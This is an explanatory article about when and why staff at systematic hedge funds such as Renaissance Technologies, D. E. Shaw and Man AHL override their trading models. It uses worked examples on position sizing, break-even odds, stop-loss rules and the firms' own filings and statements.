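# When people override the models at systematic hedge funds

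## How a systematic fund trades, and where people can step in

A hedge fund is a private investment pool, open mostly to institutions and wealthy people, that can borrow heavily and profit from both rising and falling prices. In a systematic hedge fund, coded rules or statistical models generate the trades, and people have little or no daily choice over what the fund holds. In a discretionary fund, a manager makes the final decision on each trade, even if she consults software first. The investment firm Research Affiliates similarly says that people design a systematic fund's algorithms, which then "operate independently when used in live trading".

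Models at systematic funds do not run entirely independently of people, who choose the data, write and revise the models, set limits on them and watch them trade. Occasionally, someone also decides that a model should not make the trade it is about to make. An override is a human decision, outside the coded rules, that changes what the live model would have traded. Whether overrides help or hurt investors is hard to settle, partly because firms publish their rules and anecdotes but almost never a log of interventions. A more basic difficulty is that ordinary events inside a systematic fund can look exactly like an override to outsiders, so it is necessary to understand how the fund works before interpreting its behaviour.

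The best-known firm of this kind is Renaissance Technologies, which the mathematician Jim Simons founded on Long Island. Simons said the firm's rule was never to override the computer. D. E. Shaw, in New York, uses systematic, discretionary and hybrid strategies, according to the *Investment Approach* page on its website, which reports more than $60 billion in investment and committed capital as of September 2024. Man AHL, which dates from 1987, is the London-based systematic business of Man Group, a listed asset manager.

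Man Group has merged Man AHL with Numeric, its quantitative stock-picking business, into a $156bn platform called Man Systematic, according to Hedgeweek's *AI and talent war big factors in Man Group's quant revamp*, which relays a Business Insider report. Hedgeweek dates the merger to June without giving a year. It was presumably 2026, since Reuters described the two divisions as still separate when it covered the group's half-year results in mid-2025. Man Group (2026) lists "Systematic" among its offerings in a February statement, and the new name comes from a page by the fund distributor GSFM, *Man Systematic (formerly Man AHL)*. Nearly everything the business did and filed before the merger is under the name Man AHL.

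### Two kinds of strategy

Trend following is the simpler of the two strategies that matter most here. A trend follower buys markets that have been rising and sells short those that have been falling, usually through futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. Futures traders put down only a deposit, called margin, so they can control a large position with a modest amount of cash. Graham Capital, which runs such strategies, describes algorithms that examine past prices over windows from less than a day to several months. The strategy makes money when trends last and loses money when they reverse soon after starting, because the fund keeps buying near the top and selling near the bottom.

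In market-neutral statistical arbitrage, a model ranks hundreds or thousands of stocks by their predicted returns relative to one another. The fund buys the stocks at the top of the ranking and shorts those at the bottom in equal amounts. If it holds $100m of each and the whole market drops 5%, it loses $5m on the stocks it owns and gains $5m on the ones it shorted. If the stocks it owns beat the ones it shorted by half a percentage point, it earns $500,000 whatever the market does. The edge on any one stock is tiny, so these funds hold a great many positions and borrow to enlarge them. D. E. Shaw's longest-running strategy, which applies quantitative models to inefficiencies in global equity markets, is close to this.

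The two strategies tempt people to intervene in different ways. A trend follower may hold a large position in gold or the yen, and people at the firm are likely to have opinions about those markets. A stock fund may hold two thousand small positions, too many for people to have opinions about, but someone there may know of news, such as a takeover bid, that the data do not yet contain. D. E. Shaw gives a similar case as one reason for its hybrid strategies, saying that a quantitative forecast may miss an unusual event that the firm's analysts know about.

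### From price data to a filled order

Suppose copper has climbed for three months, and a trend-following fund is about to buy it.

The fund first needs clean data. Prices arrive from outside suppliers with gaps and mistakes, and staff decide what to collect and what to repair. Man-AHL Diversified I's *Form 10-K*, the 2025 annual report of a US partnership that invests in Man AHL's main futures programme, describes data cleaning as complex and "often manual". It warns that when data are wrong or incomplete, the adviser "may, and often will," go on producing forecasts from what it has. So a person who corrects a bad copper price changes the trade before any model runs. Few would call this maintenance an override, but it involves human judgement.

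Each model uses the cleaned prices to compute a signal, a numerical prediction of copper's return. Man AHL's programme uses signals on timescales from intraday to several months, and they can disagree. After a week in which copper fell, a fast model's signal may be slightly negative while the slow models' signals are still strongly positive. The system combines them into a single forecast, for example on a scale from −1 (fully short) to +1 (fully long).

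Portfolio construction then turns the forecasts for all markets into target positions. The code accounts for how volatile copper's price is, how closely it tracks other holdings such as aluminium, and what copper costs to trade. Next, risk limits cap the size of a position or of the whole portfolio. US regulators and exchanges set some of these caps, limiting how many contracts one firm may hold in certain commodities.

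The difference between the target and what the fund already owns becomes an order, which execution software splits and sends to brokers. Trading costs matter a good deal at this step, and Man AHL pointed out in an article published in HedgeNordic (2023) that they weigh more heavily on fast models, which trade more and so incur the gap between buying and selling prices more often.

The last step is reconciliation, in which the fund checks its own record of positions against its brokers' records. *Live Trading*, part of the documentation for the open-source trading platform NautilusTrader, lists reconciliation and outside activity among the things a simulation may not reproduce. If a manager sells copper by hand and changes nothing else, reconciliation will show that the fund holds less than its target, and the system will buy the copper back. A lasting override has to change the target itself,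 the list of markets, or the switch that allows orders to go out.

### Sizing the copper position

Volatility is the usual measure of how violently a price moves: the standard deviation of its returns, stated per year. Many systematic funds fix a volatility for the fund as a whole and let each position follow from it. Targets vary even within one firm. Investment Week reported an 8% target for one Man AHL fund, while a broker's page, RCM Alternatives' *AHL Diversified Guernsey USD Tranche A*, gives roughly 13% to 16% for another. In its simplest form, for a fund that trades a single market, the rule is:

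position = capital × (target volatility ÷ market volatility) × signal strength

Suppose a fund has $100m, an annual volatility target of 10% and a full-strength signal of 1 in copper, whose volatility is 20% a year. Under the rule, the fund holds $100m × (10% ÷ 20%) × 1, or $50m of copper. If copper's volatility were 5%, the position would be $200m, twice the fund's capital, which is why funds of this type need futures and borrowing.

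If copper's volatility then doubles to 40%, the same rule gives $100m × (10% ÷ 40%) × 1, or $25m, and the fund sells half its copper. The fund's risk on the position is the same as before volatility rose, because a typical year's swing is $10m both before ($50m × 20%) and after ($25m × 40%). The sale follows from the rule, and nobody at the fund decides anything that day, though a reporter who learned of it might well write that the managers had lost their nerve.

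The fund could also end up holding $25m for other reasons. The signal might have fallen from 1 to 0.5 with volatility unchanged. A limit written into the code might have halved every position after a certain loss. Or a manager might have ordered the cut. Only the manager's order is an override, but the sale looks the same in every case. Anyone who infers human intervention from a sudden drop in a fund's positions therefore has to rule out the automatic causes first.

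The rule's weakness is that it reacts slowly to sudden changes in volatility, which helps explain why people want to step in. A fund cannot observe today's volatility, so it estimates it from past returns. *A trend following deep dive*, an article from the hedge fund trade association AIMA, uses a one-month window to size positions in its model of a fast trend follower. Suppose the fund averages squared returns equally over the last 21 trading days and copper's true volatility jumps overnight from 20% to 40%. On the first day the fund is running twice the risk it meant to. After five days the estimate has reached only about 26%, and the rule still holds about $38m. It holds about $32m after ten days and gets down to $25m only after a month. An article on Risk.net, *Volatility scaling unravels as market patterns shift*, reports that several investment firms complain that the technique copes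 badly with sudden bursts of volatility after long calm. A manager who cuts to $25m on the first day is making the same cut the code will make later if volatility stays high, but she will have sold unnecessarily if the burst passes within the week.

### Ways to intervene, from narrow to wide

The table lists the main forms of intervention, starting with the narrowest, and shows how each would affect a fund that holds $50m of copper.

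| Form | What the person does | Effect on the copper position |
|---|---|---|
| Execution choice | Slows, hurries or reroutes an order | The fund reaches the same target at a different time or price |
| Blocking one trade | Stops a single order before it goes out | Unchanged today, but the model generates the order again at its next run |
| Exclusion | Takes copper off the list of markets the model may trade | Goes to zero or stays frozen until someone restores copper to the list |
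| Deleveraging | Cuts all positions, and the borrowing behind them | Falls to $25m if the cut is one half, and every other holding halves too |
| Switching off a model | Removes one model's signals and leaves the others running | Loses whatever part of the position came from that model |
| Kill switch | Cancels all the system's orders and stops it trading | Stays at $50m |

The kill switch in the last row, which market regulators also write rules about, has the widest reach of all but removes no risk from the portfolio. It stops the volatility rule along with everything else, so if copper becomes volatile an hour later, the fund still owns $50m of it until a person sells. A kill switch suits a system that is sending faulty orders, while deleveraging is the relevant tool when the orders are correct but losses are mounting.

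It can be hard to tell whether an execution choice is an override. A trader who spreads an order over the afternoon to get a better price is still carrying out the model's decision. If he waits three days because he expects copper to fall, he is acting on his own forecast, though the fund's records may still show the delay as execution.

Model changes and coded limits resemble overrides but are distinct from them. A model change is a tested and approved revision of the code or its parameters, and it alters all later trades. Man-AHL Diversified I's 10-K describes how researchers ordinarily develop new models, test them extensively and bring them into the programme gradually. A coded limit is a restriction that someone set in advance and that takes effect without a new decision. The documentation for RustyBT, an open-source trading library, gives a simple example of circuit breakers that trip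 at a 10% drawdown (the fall from the fund's latest peak) or a fixed loss in one day. The judgement behind such a limit may be years old by the time it trips. The volatility rule is also a coded limit.

An override differs from a model change or a standing policy mainly in its timing and scope. Shortening the volatility window from a month to two weeks for all markets, after months of testing, is a model change. Shortening it on a Tuesday afternoon because copper is falling, and planning to change it back on Friday, is an override made through a configuration file. The same distinction applies to exclusions. AHL Partners, Man AHL's legal entity, says in its *Part 2A of Form ADV* (2024), a brochure filed with the US securities regulator, that it typically applies an exclusion list that may cover arms, tobacco and coal stocks. That list is standing policy, whereas excluding one company this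 morning because of a rumour would be an override.

AHL Partners reserves the right to modify its strategies without investors' consent, and warns that new and modified ones "may not be thoroughly tested in production trading" before clients' money goes into them. Although the warning is partly legal caution, it means an investor who hears of a "model change" cannot tell from the phrase how much testing came first.

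### Why "fully systematic" is a matter of degree

An old awards profile on Risk.net, *AHL Alpha*, calls Man AHL's strategy "wholly systematic", and the firm's recent filings describe investment decisions as "entirely driven by mathematical models". In one of those filings, a 10-K, the managers also write that the adviser has tools "to allow for human intervention" when its systems malfunction seriously. The strategy can be systematic and still allow intervention because the adviser relies on models to choose trades, rather than giving its staff "trade-by-trade discretion", but staff can still stop those trades.

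The managers mention regular reviews of the portfolios, with adjustments "when necessary" for changes in factors such as correlation and liquidity, but they don't specify whether a person or a program makes the adjustments. They then write that the adviser "also" has a systematic process for responding to volatility. The word "also" suggests that people do some of the reviewing, but it is weak evidence on its own.

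Much of the human judgement in a systematic fund comes when people design the system, long before any crisis. AIMA built proxies from a few either-or design choices, including speed, to reproduce the spread of results among trend-following funds. Such choices can matter more than a later override would. Man AHL observed in the HedgeNordic article that the slowest trend models cannot switch to a short position within one to three months. When shares plunged in early 2020, the speed people had chosen for a fund years before largely determined whether it could profit from the fall.

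A fund's label is a poor guide to how it trades. Research Affiliates describes researchers searching the descriptions of self-declared systematic and discretionary hedge funds for words that distinguished the two groups. "Algorithmic" did, but "quant" did not and, if anything, appeared more often among the discretionary funds. Even specialists can misclassify funds. AIMA recalls that one member of a trend-following index, up by double digits in 2009 while the rest were flat or losing money, turned out to be a discretionary fund.

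## Theory: when overriding a model should help and when it should hurt

Suppose the copper fund's model is about to buy and a manager thinks it should not. Nobody knows yet whether the trade will make money, so a policy on overrides has to be based on what she could know in advance. People who would leave the model alone mostly cite backtests and the weakness of human judgement under stress. Those who would step in cite facts the model lacks and the risk that a fund with borrowed money will fail before its model recovers.

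### The backtest argument

Simons argued against overriding models because overrides cannot be backtested. A backtest simulates how a set of rules would have performed on past data. In a public lecture partly transcribed in *Jim Simons* (Hopkins, 2021), he said that nobody can study the past and work out whether the boss would have changed his mind. He made the same point in a 2010 talk at MIT, transcribed by the investment firm Alpha Architect (2013). At some firms, the model only advises a trader, who takes the advice if he likes it. To simulate such a firm, Simons said, a researcher would need to know how the trader felt when he got out of bed thirteen years ago.

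Suppose a model earned 8% a year in its backtest, and a manager then blocks some of its trades. The fund's expected return is now 8% minus whatever the blocked trades would have contributed, which nobody has estimated. If those trades would have lost money, she is adding to returns. So Simons's reasoning shows that the fund no longer knows how good its strategy is, not that the strategy has got worse. Alpha Architect goes further and thinks discretion probably lowers the ceiling on a model's performance without raising the floor. That may be true, but it needs evidence about the people doing the overriding, which the backtest argument doesn't include.

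Overrides also make it harder to learn from live trading. A fund compares its live results with the backtest to find out whether the model is decaying. If people have been blocking trades, a gap between the two could come from the model or from the people. The fund can mostly solve this problem by paper trading a copy of the model without overrides, but paper trades don't show how real orders would have moved the market.

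Researchers tend to pick the model that did best on past data, so its backtest usually overstates what it will earn, even without overrides. Harvey, Rattray and colleagues (2017) report in *Man vs. Machine* that some large investors avoid systematic funds because they "only use data from the past". A manager's experience also comes from the past, and usually from less of it, so this complaint is a poor reason to prefer the manager's judgement in general, though it is a better reason to doubt that a backtest covers every situation the fund will meet.

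How much overrides spoil the record depends on how often they happen and when. Blocking one trade in ten thousand leaves the backtest almost as informative as before, but switching everything off for one week in a decade may make it noticeably less informative if that week contains the decade's largest loss or rebound.

### The break-even condition

Blocking trades raises expected profit only if the trades a person flags have, as a group, a negative expected return. For any group of trades:

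expected profit per trade = (chance of being right × average gain) − (chance of being wrong × average loss)

Take a model that is right 52% of the time and gains or loses $1,000 on each trade. It makes $520 − $480, or $40, on average. Now a manager flags 1,000 of its trades, and it turns out that 51% of them would have been right. She has some skill, since she has picked out trades that are worse than the model's average. But those trades would still have made $20 each, so blocking them costs the fund $20,000. She adds to profit only if the flagged trades are right less than 50% of the time. At 48%, blocking them saves $40,000. (Trading costs shift the line slightly in her favour. If each trade costs $10 to make, she breaks even at 50.5%.)

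The 50% threshold applies only when gains and losses are equal in size. A trend follower might be right on 40% of its trades and gain twice as much on each winner as it loses on each loser. Blocking its flagged trades then helps only if they are right less than a third of the time, and a manager who judged them by how often they lose would block many profitable ones.

It takes years to find out whether a manager's overrides help. Suppose the fund wants a test with a 5% false-alarm rate (two-sided) and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. To distinguish flagged trades that are right 48% of the time from the model's usual 52%, it needs about 1,200 flagged trades, which takes nearly five years at one per trading day. That would show only that the flagged trades are worse than average. To show that they are right less than half the time, when the true figure is 48%, the fund needs about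 4,900, or almost twenty years of daily flags. Both figures assume that the trades are independent, and twenty flags prompted by the same piece of news are closer to one observation than to twenty. A manager who intervenes only in crises will not flag enough trades in her career for this test to measure her skill.

### Broken legs

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the best-known argument for overriding a model. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), he imagined a formula that predicts whether a professor will go to the cinema on a given evening. Someone who knows that the professor has just broken his leg will predict better than the formula, because the injury is decisive and the formula doesn't account for it.

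Meehl did not advocate overruling formulas, although *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of his work, credits him with analysing the logic of expert judgement even-handedly. He worried that people see broken legs where there are none. Pollock, in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, quotes a later preface in which Meehl counted 136 studies of expert judgement against mechanical prediction and found that no more than 5% favoured the experts. However, overriding a model means letting the formula run and stepping in occasionally, which is different from a contest between an expert and a formula. Later experiments examine overriding directly.

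Overrides for broken legs can break even with a lower share of correct flags than Meehl's count might suggest. In the example above, an ordinary trade makes only $40 on average, so blocking one by mistake gives up little, while a trade with a true broken leg is certain to lose $1,000. Blocking every flagged trade breaks even if one in 26 has a true broken leg and the other 25 are ordinary.

That calculation assumes the false alarms are average trades, but they may be more profitable than average. Some stock models buy shares that have just fallen, often on bad news, and a person who has read the news will find those purchases the hardest to accept. If the model makes its money by holding what other investors are reluctant to hold, the trades that look worst are among its best, and blocking them costs more than blocking trades at random.

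Markets also differ from cinema visits in that the price usually reflects a fact once it is public. Suppose a stock fund is short a company at $40 when a rival bids $60 for it, and the shares jump to $59. The model has no data on bids, so it predicts that the jump will reverse and produces an order to short more. A person can see that the usual reversal won't happen. But if the bid has a 95% chance of succeeding, and the shares would drop back to $40 if it failed, the new short has an expected profit of zero before costs (a 95% chance of losing $1 against a 5% chance of gaining $19). Blocking the order saves the trading costs and avoids a risk that the model can't measure, but it doesn't recover the $19 a share that the fund has already lost on its original short. Decisive facts that are not yet in the price often come from inside the company, and a fund that learns one will usually have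 to stop trading the stock altogether.

The clearest broken legs therefore involve the model's inputs. Suppose a company splits each share into ten and the price goes from $400 to $40. If the data supplier fails to adjust for the split, the model registers a 90% fall and generates a huge order to buy. A person who notices the error can tell that the order is wrong without having a view on the company.

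Rob Carver, who used to work at Man AHL, takes a broader view of what people can contribute in *Computers vs Humans* (2016). He thinks skilled traders are better than computers at interpreting novel or unquantifiable information, and doubts that anyone could have written a program to bet against US mortgage debt in 2006 for the reasons human investors did. But those investors were coming up with their own trades, which takes much more foresight than noticing a bad price. Carver guesses that about 0.01% of investors have both the skill and the discipline for it.

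### Deciding whether the model is broken

A harder decision comes when a model has lost a great deal of money and someone has to decide whether to switch it off. The model may have stopped working because the pattern it exploited has disappeared or reversed. Or it may be sound and have had a bad month. Bayes' rule gives the probability that it is broken:

chance it is broken, given the loss = (prior × chance of the loss if broken) ÷ (total chance of the loss)

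The prior is the probability someone would have given, before the loss, that the model was broken. Suppose it is 2%, and the fund then has a loss so large that it would happen in 1 month in 1,000 if the model works and 1 month in 20 if it is broken. Imagine 100,000 such models. Of the 2,000 that are broken, 100 would have the loss that month, and of the 98,000 that work, 98 would. So 100 of the 198 models with the loss are broken, or about 50%.

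The answer depends heavily on the 1 in 1,000 figure, which often comes from a bell curve. Market returns have fat tails, so extreme results are more common than a bell curve implies. If a working model really has a 1 in 100 chance of the loss, then 980 working models have it instead of 98, and the chance that a model with the loss is broken drops to about 9%. The answer also depends on the prior.

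| Prior chance that the model is broken | Chance of the loss if it works | Chance that it is broken, given the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 2% | 1 in 100 | 9% |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 85% |
| 10% | 1 in 100 | 36% |

In practice nobody knows these inputs to within a factor of ten, so two competent managers at the same fund could look at the same loss and reasonably disagree.

A manager also has to know how high the probability must be before switching off makes sense. Kaminski and Lo (2014), in *When Do Stop-Loss Rules Stop Losses?*, derived the threshold for an investor who moves from a strategy into cash:

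minimum chance it is broken = (return if working − cash return) ÷ (return if working − return if broken)

Suppose a strategy makes 10% a year when it works and loses 10% when it is broken, and cash pays 4%. The manager should switch the strategy off if the probability that it is broken is above 6 ÷ 20, or 30%, so she should switch it off at 50% and keep running it at 9%. If a broken strategy earns nothing instead of losing 10%, the threshold rises to 6 ÷ 10, or 60%, and she should keep running it in both cases.

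That second kind of failure, in which the edge disappears, is hard to detect from one bad month. Suppose returns follow a bell curve and the working model averages 6% a year above cash, with volatility of 10%. If the edge vanishes and volatility stays the same, the 1-in-1,000 loss becomes roughly a 1-in-570 loss. Seeing it raises the probability that the model is broken from 2% to only about 3%. The main example's 1-in-20 figure makes sense only if being broken means something violent, such as many other funds dumping the same stocks.

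Quiet decay is more likely to appear as a long stretch of mediocre results, which is one reason investors watch drawdowns. Van Hemert, Ganz and colleagues (2020), in *Drawdowns*, calculated the probability of reaching a given drawdown under different assumptions about returns. A fund needs this probability because even a working model has many chances of a bad month. Over ten years, a loss with a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring each month will hit about 11% of working models at least once, and a loss with a 1 in 100 chance will hit about 70%. Van Hemert and colleagues, several of whom worked at Man Group, also note that estimates of the maximum drawdown are more uncertain than those of common risk measures.

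Investors faced this question in 2025, when an index of trend-following funds had lost 18.6% over twelve months. AdvisorAnalyst's *Riding Out the Storm* relays one commentator's case for patience. He or she argues that such losses are rare but not unheard of, and that the index gained 82.5% after a similar one in early 2019. The rarity of the loss is an estimate of how often a working strategy would lose that much, not how often a broken one would. One rebound is also weak evidence that another will follow.

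Returns after a loss can also differ from the average. Kaminski and Lo show that if returns follow a random walk, so that past losses don't predict future ones, leaving a strategy that beats cash on average always lowers the fund's expected return. Leaving can raise it if returns have momentum, meaning that bad months tend to follow bad months. A sufficient condition is that the correlation between one month's return and the next be at least as large as the monthly Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above cash divided by volatility. For a fund with an annual Sharpe ratio of 1, the monthly figure is 0.29, which they call "a significant hurdle". If returns tend to reverse, leaving does more harm than under a random walk because the fund is in cash during the recovery.

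The relevant momentum here is in the fund's own returns. A trend follower exploits momentum in the price of copper, but its bad months don't necessarily come in runs. When a stock fund's positions have fallen because other investors had to sell, the months after the loss may be unusually good. If the expected return of a working model rises from 10% to 20%, the threshold in the first example rises from 30% to 53%, so even a 50% chance that the model is broken no longer justifies switching it off.

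### Paying for lower risk, and surviving

An override that lowers expected return may still be worth making if it reduces risk enough. Leaving a strategy at random moments is a poor way to reduce risk. Suppose a strategy earns 6% a year above cash with volatility of 10%, and a manager takes the fund out of it a tenth of the time, for reasons unrelated to its returns. By Kaminski and Lo's random-walk formulas, the return above cash drops to 5.4% and volatility to about 9.5%. Keeping every position 5% smaller all the time would have given the same volatility and a return of 5.7% above cash.

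A temporary cut makes more sense when risk has jumped. Money compounds at roughly the average return minus half the variance (the square of volatility), so a strategy with an average return of 6% and volatility of 10% grows at about 5.5% a year. If volatility rises to 40% and the average return stays at 6%, the strategy shrinks by about 2% a year. Halving the positions cuts the average return to 3% and volatility to 20%, so the strategy grows at about 1% a year. The volatility rule would eventually make the same cut, so an override helps only in the days before it does.

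Evidence is mixed on whether the protection from coded stop-loss rules, which sell after a set loss, comes with lower returns. In a thesis on US stocks, Dai (2021) found that the rules had lower average returns than an optimal benchmark but reduced both overall and downside risk, especially in falling markets. Kaminski and Lo tested rules that moved from US share futures into Treasury futures between 1993 and 2011. Rules that reacted within days mostly lost money, while some that worked over months both raised returns and reduced volatility. However, that period favored switching from shares to Treasuries, and results for an ordinary holding of shares may not apply to a hedge fund's model.

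Borrowing makes the case for cutting risk much stronger. In *The Limits of Arbitrage*, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) point out that real arbitrageurs are a few specialists using other people's money, unlike the textbook investor, who buys something cheap and sells a near-equivalent at a higher price with no capital and no risk. Arbitrage can therefore fail in extreme conditions, when prices have moved furthest from fundamental value and the opportunity is greatest.

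Suppose a stock fund with $100m of capital is long $400m of stocks and short another $400m. The longs fall 15 percentage points behind the shorts and then outperform them by 20 points, so the model's forecast proves right in the end.

| What happens | Capital at the low | Capital after the recovery |
|---|---|---|
| The fund holds on and its lenders wait | $40m | $120m |
| The fund holds on and its lenders force a sale at the low | $40m | $40m |
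| The fund halves its positions after the first 5 points of loss | $60m | $100m |

Halving the positions costs $20m if the lenders wait and saves $60m if they force a sale. The cut raises expected capital whenever the chance of a forced sale is above one in four, so a manager who believes in the model completely could still order it.

The example assumes that the fund's own selling doesn't move prices. If many funds hold the same stocks and all sell at once, they deepen their own losses, as quant funds did in August 2007. A fund also has much less reason to sell at the low if its investors and lenders can't pull their money quickly. And because a fund can foresee that lenders may panic, the need to survive is at least as good a reason to borrow less from the start, or to code a limit in advance, as it is to rely on someone to override the model during the crisis.

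### Binding oneself in advance

Commitment is the idea that people should give up a choice because they expect to make it badly. Carver gives an example in a book introduction that he reads aloud in the Top Traders Unplugged podcast *A Solution For Avoiding Irrational Decisions*. He was about to buy in his London office on 23 January 2009, and "everything had happened as expected", but he hesitated in case the financial industry really was imploding. He says his personal investments did significantly better once he had made the process entirely systematic, though this is one investor's account of his own results. The exchange operator CME Group's guide *System-Based vs. Discretionary Trading* says that some traders find discipline far easier without discretion, but get a system's full benefit only if they follow it to the letter.

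Traders may also be more reluctant to realise losses than gains, and *Stop Loss and Investment Returns* cites earlier work that recommends imposing stop-loss orders on them for this reason. Kaminski and Lo's rule guards against this reluctance and against a "snake-bite" effect, in which someone who has lost money in a strategy is slow to return to it. Their rule therefore sets when to re-enter as well as when to exit. A manager who switches off a model by judgement must also decide when to switch it back on, and may put that off until the recovery is over.

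A manager who commits in advance to following the model gives up the chance to act on information that arrives later. Suppose she would otherwise intervene in ten crises. In two of them she knows something decisive and saves the fund 5% each time, but in the other eight she panics and costs it 2% each time. Her interventions lose 6% overall, so the fund should prevent them. If she panicked in only three, they would gain 4%, and the fund should allow them. Commitment is right for managers who are bad enough at telling the two situations apart, and those who need it most may be the least likely to think so. The fund also has to enforce the commitment, which is difficult when the person making it owns the firm.

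### Turning overrides into rules

Defenders of the pure rule have a good reply to most of these cases for intervention, which is that if the grounds for an override recur, researchers can code them as a rule and test it. Takeover bids are common, so researchers can add a rule that stops the model from trading any company with a bid outstanding, and check it on hundreds of past bids. A fund can do the same for unadjusted share splits or for losses that threaten its borrowing. Research Affiliates' *Stop the Losses* describes applying stop-losses to whole quantitative strategies as well as to single positions, which turns the decision to switch off a losing strategy into a coded limit.

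Carver replies that a fund that can backtest a way of switching its models on and off, which he doubts is possible, is back to being systematic. Without such a backtest, he finds it "just plain stupid" that people who know they cannot predict markets think they can predict how trading systems will perform in them.

He is right about a manager who switches off a trend model because she feels trends are over. His argument is weaker against someone who has noticed that the model's assumptions no longer hold. The first time a futures price falls below zero, a program that computes percentage returns will produce nonsense, and a person can see this without predicting anything. No backtest could have covered the event, because there was no earlier case to test. Even an event that happens three times in a decade is untestable, because it will never supply the hundreds of examples a statistical test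 needs.

A fund can still write rules for when a person must step in. It might require a review when volatility passes a set level, an input falls outside its historical range, or a losing streak exceeds the longest one in the backtest. Researchers can test how often these rules would have triggered a review in the past, but not what the person would have done next, which was Simons's objection.

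## What the firms say and file about their own rules

Several firms have said something publicly about when their staff may override the models, but seldom in enough detail for outsiders to check whether they followed their own rules. Their statements come from public talks, press interviews, marketing pages and legal filings. A founder who simplifies in a lecture risks little, but a firm that leaves a risk out of its investor documents may be sued if that risk later loses investors money, so its lawyers have reason to include everything that might happen. The most useful filings are 10-K annual reports and Form ADV brochures. The US securities regulator does not vouch for the contents of these brochures, as AHL Partners notes on the cover of its brochure.

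In these filings, "discretionary" is a legal term that means only that clients let the adviser trade without asking them first. AHL Partners has "full discretionary" authority over its clients' portfolios, and reported $63.8bn under management on that basis in March 2024. A fully automated fund can be discretionary in this sense, so the word is not evidence that people choose the trades.

### Renaissance: "never" and "on occasion"

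Simons gave Renaissance's rule its best-known wording in the American Mathematical Society's Einstein Public Lecture. He said that "we never override the computer", according to Hopkins's partial transcript. He explained that nobody at Renaissance comes in one day and says a trade the computer has chosen is crazy. He added that the firm sticks with the rule and that it has worked. The abstract he submitted beforehand, *Mathematics, common sense, and good luck* (Simons, 2014), mentions only "Ruminations on Science, Finance, and Philanthropy".

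The firm's success is weak evidence for the rule. Renaissance may have prospered because its models were unusually good, and a firm with the same models and an occasional veto might have done slightly better or slightly worse. Simons had also given a more personal reason for giving up judgement in his 2010 talk at MIT, in a passage that Alpha Architect transcribed. When he traded on fundamentals, he would feel like a genius one morning and an idiot the next, depending on what his positions had done overnight. "We were pretty good at it," he said, but it didn't seem to be a way to live, so by his own account losses were not why he gave up discretion.

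Renaissance Technologies' *Form ADV* (2020), a legal filing dated 30 March, states that the firm makes the trades its computers generate but "on occasion intervenes in its computer trading systems". It does so in rare circumstances when it thinks risk is substantially higher than the trading models indicate. It also intervenes to correct or update data and operational parameters and to address regulatory matters, and it may intervene in other "exceptional or compelling circumstances".

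Stepping in because the models understate risk is an override in the full sense. Renaissance uses separate models for forecasts, risk, trading costs and overall market exposure, so a person can overrule the risk model without changing the forecasts. At the copper fund, for example, someone might sell part of the position by hand in the days before the volatility rule responds to a jump in copper's volatility.

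Much data correction is probably clerical, but "operational parameters" could include anything from a broker's account number to the amount a fund may borrow. A manager who lowers the borrowing limit in a bad week, intending to raise it later, has deleveraged the fund, though on paper the change is only a parameter update.

Renaissance notes in the brochure that regulators restricted short sales in March 2020 in response to the coronavirus pandemic. A model with no data on a new ban in one country will keep producing orders to short stocks there until somebody stops it. The firm also warns that its funds may cap or shrink some positions because of rules that would otherwise force them to disclose confidential information.

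Simons's "never" and the brochure's "on occasion" cannot both be literally true of the same firm at the same time. They conflict less if he was speaking only about forecasts. His example was someone who finds a trade crazy, and none of the three specific reasons in the brochure is a belief that a forecast is wrong. But his argument also applies to risk, because a researcher can't simulate the boss's sense of danger any more than the boss's opinion of a trade. Renaissance had either changed its practice by 2020 or always allowed an exception that its founder's reasoning would rule out.

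The wording is some guide to how seriously to take the exceptions. Renaissance writes that it "intervenes" for the specific reasons, which describes something the firm does, and that it "may also decide to intervene" in exceptional circumstances, which only reserves the power to do so. A firm that had never intervened would have had little reason to write "intervenes", even on its lawyers' advice.

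Renaissance also intervenes between its own funds, which follow different strategies. It checks periodically whether trading by Medallion, its short-term, multi-asset fund family, is hurting the others. If the harm is material, the firm will try to fix it by adjusting the trading of Medallion, the other funds or both. It uses code to handle the more routine conflicts. When two funds are due to buy the same stock at the same time, the systems randomly pick which order goes first, and when one fund is buying what another is selling, an algorithm delays one of the trades. Renaissance seems to have automated its response to recurring conflicts and left unusual ones to judgement, which is roughly what defenders of the pure rule recommend.

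It isn't clear how old the intervention clause is, because Renaissance revised the brochure's risk section in 2020, partly to "disclose additional risks", without indicating which ones were new. The clause may also have changed since then. WhaleWisdom's *Renaissance Technologies LLC*, a page on a site that collects such filings, cites a more recent Form ADV from March 2025.

### D. E. Shaw: frequent overruling

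D. E. Shaw's executives have described nearly the opposite practice. The Financial Times (March 2019) interviewed several of them and reported that they "frequently use common sense to overrule their algorithms". Its reporter called this anathema in an industry that can regard human tinkering as a foible.

According to the article, D. E. Shaw quickly reduced its exposure to the Moscow stock market after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and cut its bets on Volkswagen a year later, when the carmaker's emissions-cheating scandal broke. Both events resemble the broken leg in Meehl's example.

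The examples are weak evidence that overriding works. The article omits the size of each cut, what prices did afterwards, and whether the Volkswagen bets were on a rise or a fall in the shares. Selling after the news would not have recovered the initial loss. It might have spared the fund further losses or stopped a model that buys fallen shares from buying more Volkswagen, but it might also have made the fund miss a rebound. Executives choosing examples for a journalist also tend to pick ones that sound sensible. A fair test would have to cover every shock that prompted a cut, including the false alarms.

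The claim about how often algorithms are overruled is paraphrased from a press interview. The article quotes executives by name on other subjects, but not on this one. D. E. Shaw has reprinted the article on its website, above a disclaimer that the firm does not endorse the contents or vouch for their accuracy. The firm was evidently comfortable with clients reading the article, but it has not made the claim itself.

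The Financial Times reports that some of D. E. Shaw's quantitative strategies are so fast or complex that in practice they are almost beyond human understanding. People can hardly veto single trades in these strategies on their merits, but they can exclude a company or a country, or shrink the whole strategy. The Russian and Volkswagen cuts were both of this broader kind. People at the firm could therefore overrule the models often even if nobody there could explain most of the trades.

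Other strategies need more human involvement from the start. The article describes a trade in Naspers, a South African holding company that then owned nearly a third of the Chinese technology group Tencent. The two shares normally move together, but stress in emerging markets or South African politics sometimes pushes them apart. A fund can profit by buying the one that has become too cheap and shorting the other. A model can estimate the best moment for the trade, but the newspaper reports that it works best alongside a human manager's discretion. Waiting because an election is a week away is part of the manager's job in this hybrid strategy, but it would be an override in a fully systematic one.

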